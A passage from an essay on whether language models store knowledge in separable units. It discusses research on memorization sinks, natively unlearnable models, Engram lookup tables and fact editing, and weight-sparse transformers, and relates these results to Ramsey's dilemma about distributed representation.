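Giving every item its own weights becomes impractical when there are millions of items. *Memorization Sinks* describes a design in which items share weights. In each feedforward network, some neurons are active for every document, and the rest form a pool. Each document activates a fixed, random subset of the pool, which the program computes from the document's identity. Training is otherwise normal, and nobody specifies which information should be stored in which neurons.

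The method relies on interference, the forgetting caused by later training, which was only a nuisance in the networks of 1989. When a document appears, both the shared neurons and its pool neurons learn its peculiarities. The shared neurons then train on every other document and tend to lose those peculiarities, much as McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot the sums it had learned. The pool neurons train on only a fraction of the other documents, so they lose less. Once the pool neurons predict the document well, little error is left for the shared neurons to learn from. Patterns common to many documents, such as grammar, keep being reinforced in the shared neurons.

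Ghosal and colleagues first tested this on a model with 344 million weights. They trained it on 100 children's stories, repeated 128 times each, mixed with 20,000 others, and then switched off the whole pool. The loss on the repeated stories rose from almost nothing to about two thirds of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. The model still predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary one. Models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights gave similar results on more varied text. But switching off the whole pool removes all the memorised documents together.

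In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, the same three researchers (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) trained a model with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles and made each article separately removable. Each layer has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others, and each article uses 100 from the pool. A pool neuron therefore serves about 6,000,000 × 100/8,000 = 75,000 articles, and two articles have on average 1.25 pool neurons in common.

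The researchers wrote questions with a missing word or phrase, and counted a fact as available if the model gave the right answer a higher probability than plausible wrong ones. To remove an article, they switched off its selection of neurons and used the most similar article's selection instead. Most facts that appeared only in the removed article became unavailable, while facts that also appeared elsewhere were largely unaffected. A few facts found only in the removed article remained available, but a model retrained without that article also got most of these right, presumably by working them out. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged the article's unique facts and the shared facts at about the same rate. The design did not measurably lower scores on four general tests, where the model averaged .560 and an ordinary one .555.

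Of the results from large models, this one best answers Ramsey's dilemma. The articles share neurons, yet one can be active while another is idle, and removing one leaves the others usable. The sharing is less complete than in the four-weight illustration, but van Gelder held that superposition comes in degrees.

Ramsey could object that something outside the shared weights keeps the articles apart. When a prompt arrives, the model compares it with a stored summary of each article, finds the closest match and switches on that article's neurons. The summaries form an index with a separate entry for every article, so the index is localist. The objection has some force, but the index mainly selects which neurons to use, and the facts are stored in the weights. The index also picks out one item from the rest, which no part of the four-weight network did. However, a question that needed two articles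 would activate only the neurons of whichever article matched it more closely, so the design cannot yet reproduce a detective who combines two beliefs.

A more serious problem with deletion is that switching off an article's neurons leaves all the weights unchanged, so anyone who restores the selection gets the article back. Ghosal and colleagues note that the weights of those neurons could be set to zero permanently, but their experiments only switch selections on and off. Because articles share neurons, permanently deleting one article would also remove neurons that others use. Each deletion would remove one eightieth of the remaining pool, so after 55 deletions only (79/80)⁵⁵, or about half, would be left for the other articles. In the four-weight network, a modeller could permanently delete an item by subtracting its contribution from the weights, without changing the response to the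 other item's probe, but nobody has a record of what each article contributed to the weights in Ghosal and colleagues' network.

An article is closer to a belief than a topic is, but it still contains many propositions. More importantly, this method selects what to remove by its source rather than its content. "Dogs have fur" presumably appears in many articles, so it would survive the removal of any one of them. A person does not usually have to forget a belief separately for each place she learned it. Nothing in the method prevents someone from treating each sentence as a source, and the number of possible selections is enormous. But the researchers tried only whole articles and, in a second experiment, groups of documents on related subjects, with the Harry Potter books as the group to remove.

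### Looking facts up in a table

In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe Engram, a newer kind of table that chooses its slots by the words in the text, unlike the memory layers discussed earlier. They tested it in a model with 27 billion weights. For each token, Engram takes the short run of tokens ending there, uses several fixed formulas to turn it into slot numbers, and fetches the numbers stored in those slots. It then weights these numbers by how well they fit the context and adds them to the hidden state. Different runs sometimes get the same slot, but using several formulas reduces the harm from a clash in one of them.

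The model with the table also outperformed a model of the same size that used the same amount of computation, scoring 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a test of reasoning. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) studies similar tables for Qwen, a major family of models.

Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *EngramEdit* that turning off Engram's table badly damages factual recall but largely spares the ability to understand a passage in the prompt. The table thus separates recall from comprehension, but it does not separate individual facts from each other. It is indexed by words, so "Peter the Great" and "Catherine the Great" both use the entry for "the Great", while a reworded question about Peter may use different entries. A fact is spread over several entries, each of which can serve many facts.

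*EngramEdit* changes one fact in such a table while leaving the rest of the model alone. The method first has the model reword the fact in several ways, and finds a change to the retrieved material that would produce the new answer for all of them. It then divides this change among the entries, with a larger penalty for changing an entry that many other texts use. Suppose that a question uses one rare entry and one common one, that their changes should add up to b, and that the penalties are .1 and 1. The method minimises

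(u₁ + u₂ − b)² + .1u₁² + u₂²,

where u₁ and u₂ are the changes to the rare and the common entry. The solution is u₁ = 10b/12 and u₂ = b/12. The rare entry takes ten times as much of the change, and the total falls slightly short of b.

On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.5% of the time, and 97.0% of the time when the question was reworded in ways the method had not used. Its score on unrelated facts fell only from 86.8 to 85.2. When the model could write out its reasoning, it was nearly three times as accurate as the best rival on questions that needed several steps. This is a clear advance over earlier edits, which seldom carried over to a fact's consequences. Writing out the steps probably helps because the model can retrieve the new fact before reasoning from it, much as Clouseau could search his memory and then draw a conclusion.

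Here too, facts that can be changed separately share storage. But Cai and colleagues leave the main network unchanged, so it still contains anything it had stored about the old answer. Like the edits to ordinary models, their method may override a fact without erasing it.

Deletion is cleaner when each item has its own entries in a table. *Engram Injection* (2026) adds a separate bank of removable memories to a model and fills it with invented facts. When the researchers added the facts, recall of those chosen for deletion rose from .01 to .98. When they removed the corresponding units, it fell back to .01, while recall of the other facts stayed at .97. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) applies the same idea to image recognition. Each training example has an entry in an external memory, so forgetting an example means deleting its entry. Such systems can lose one item and nothing else, as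 Henry did, but they do so in the same localist way as the semantic networks of the 1970s.

### Removing most of the connections

Training can also encourage separation without anyone deciding where each piece of knowledge goes. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, which leaves them few connections. For each of several simple tasks, the paper reports a search for the smallest part of the model that could do the task, called the task's circuit. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Removing only a circuit's few units severely impaired performance on its task.

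A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the remaining weights could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. Sharing has decreased but not disappeared, since a weight may still take part in several circuits and do something different in each.

Nobody assigned these skills a location in the network, so the result resembles ordinary learning more than the other designs do. It still gives Ramsey's opponents only limited support. The circuits became easier to separate as storage became less distributed, as Ramsey would expect. The circuits also perform tasks, and performing a task doesn't make a circuit a belief, just as closing brackets doesn't make a component one.

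### What training does when nobody intervenes

A designed network can show that something is possible. If a billion weights can hold six million articles in shared neurons and still use them separately, neither size nor sharing prevents separation. But the articles are separate because each came with a label, which the training program used to choose neurons. The result therefore doesn't show how often a network trained without labels would separate its knowledge.

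*Memorization Sinks* includes more direct evidence about ordinary training. Ghosal and colleagues trained normal models on repeated material and then tried to delete the neurons responsible for it. One of their two methods worked well on random strings of tokens but had difficulty with natural stories, which fitted the model's general knowledge and were mixed up with it. This is relevant to the earlier suggestion that arbitrary facts would be a fairer test of Network A than facts that follow a rule. The comparison is only suggestive, however, because a random string is not a fact.

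They also prove, for a simple network and under several assumptions, that gradient descent, the method of small corrections on which backpropagation relies, will not store a memorised item separately if it can reuse the directions that serve general knowledge. It tends to find solutions with small weights. For example, the four-weight network could have answered 1 to (1, 1, 1, 1) with the weights (1, 0, 0, 0), whose squares add up to 1, and kept three weights free for other items. Training instead produced (.25, .25, .25, .25), whose squares add up to .25.

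The same example shows that the proof does not settle the dispute. The item spread over all four weights could still be separated by subtraction, though deleting neurons could not have revealed this. Natural stories may also be separable, even though they are hard to remove by deleting neurons. That difficulty shows only that ordinary training tends not to produce the easy kind of separation, in which each item has its own place.

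Training doesn't reliably separate knowledge by meaning, even when the architecture allows it. In many current models, each layer contains several feedforward networks, called experts, and the model learns which to use for each token. *Memorization Sinks* cites a 2022 finding by Barret Zoph and colleagues that experts specialise mostly in low-level features of syntax. Roland and colleagues mention a similarly disappointing result. Satvik Golechha and colleagues trained a network to form groups of units that interact little with each other, which made its circuits smaller but did not increase specialisation by task.

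Training can, however, maintain and extend a separation that someone has started. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish. They sent text labelled as Spanish to its own weights, but deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish weights, the remaining model had learned only as much Spanish from the 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000. The labelled text had made certain weights good at Spanish, and the unlabelled text then mainly changed those weights. But this experiment separated two languages, and the researchers had labelled most of the examples.
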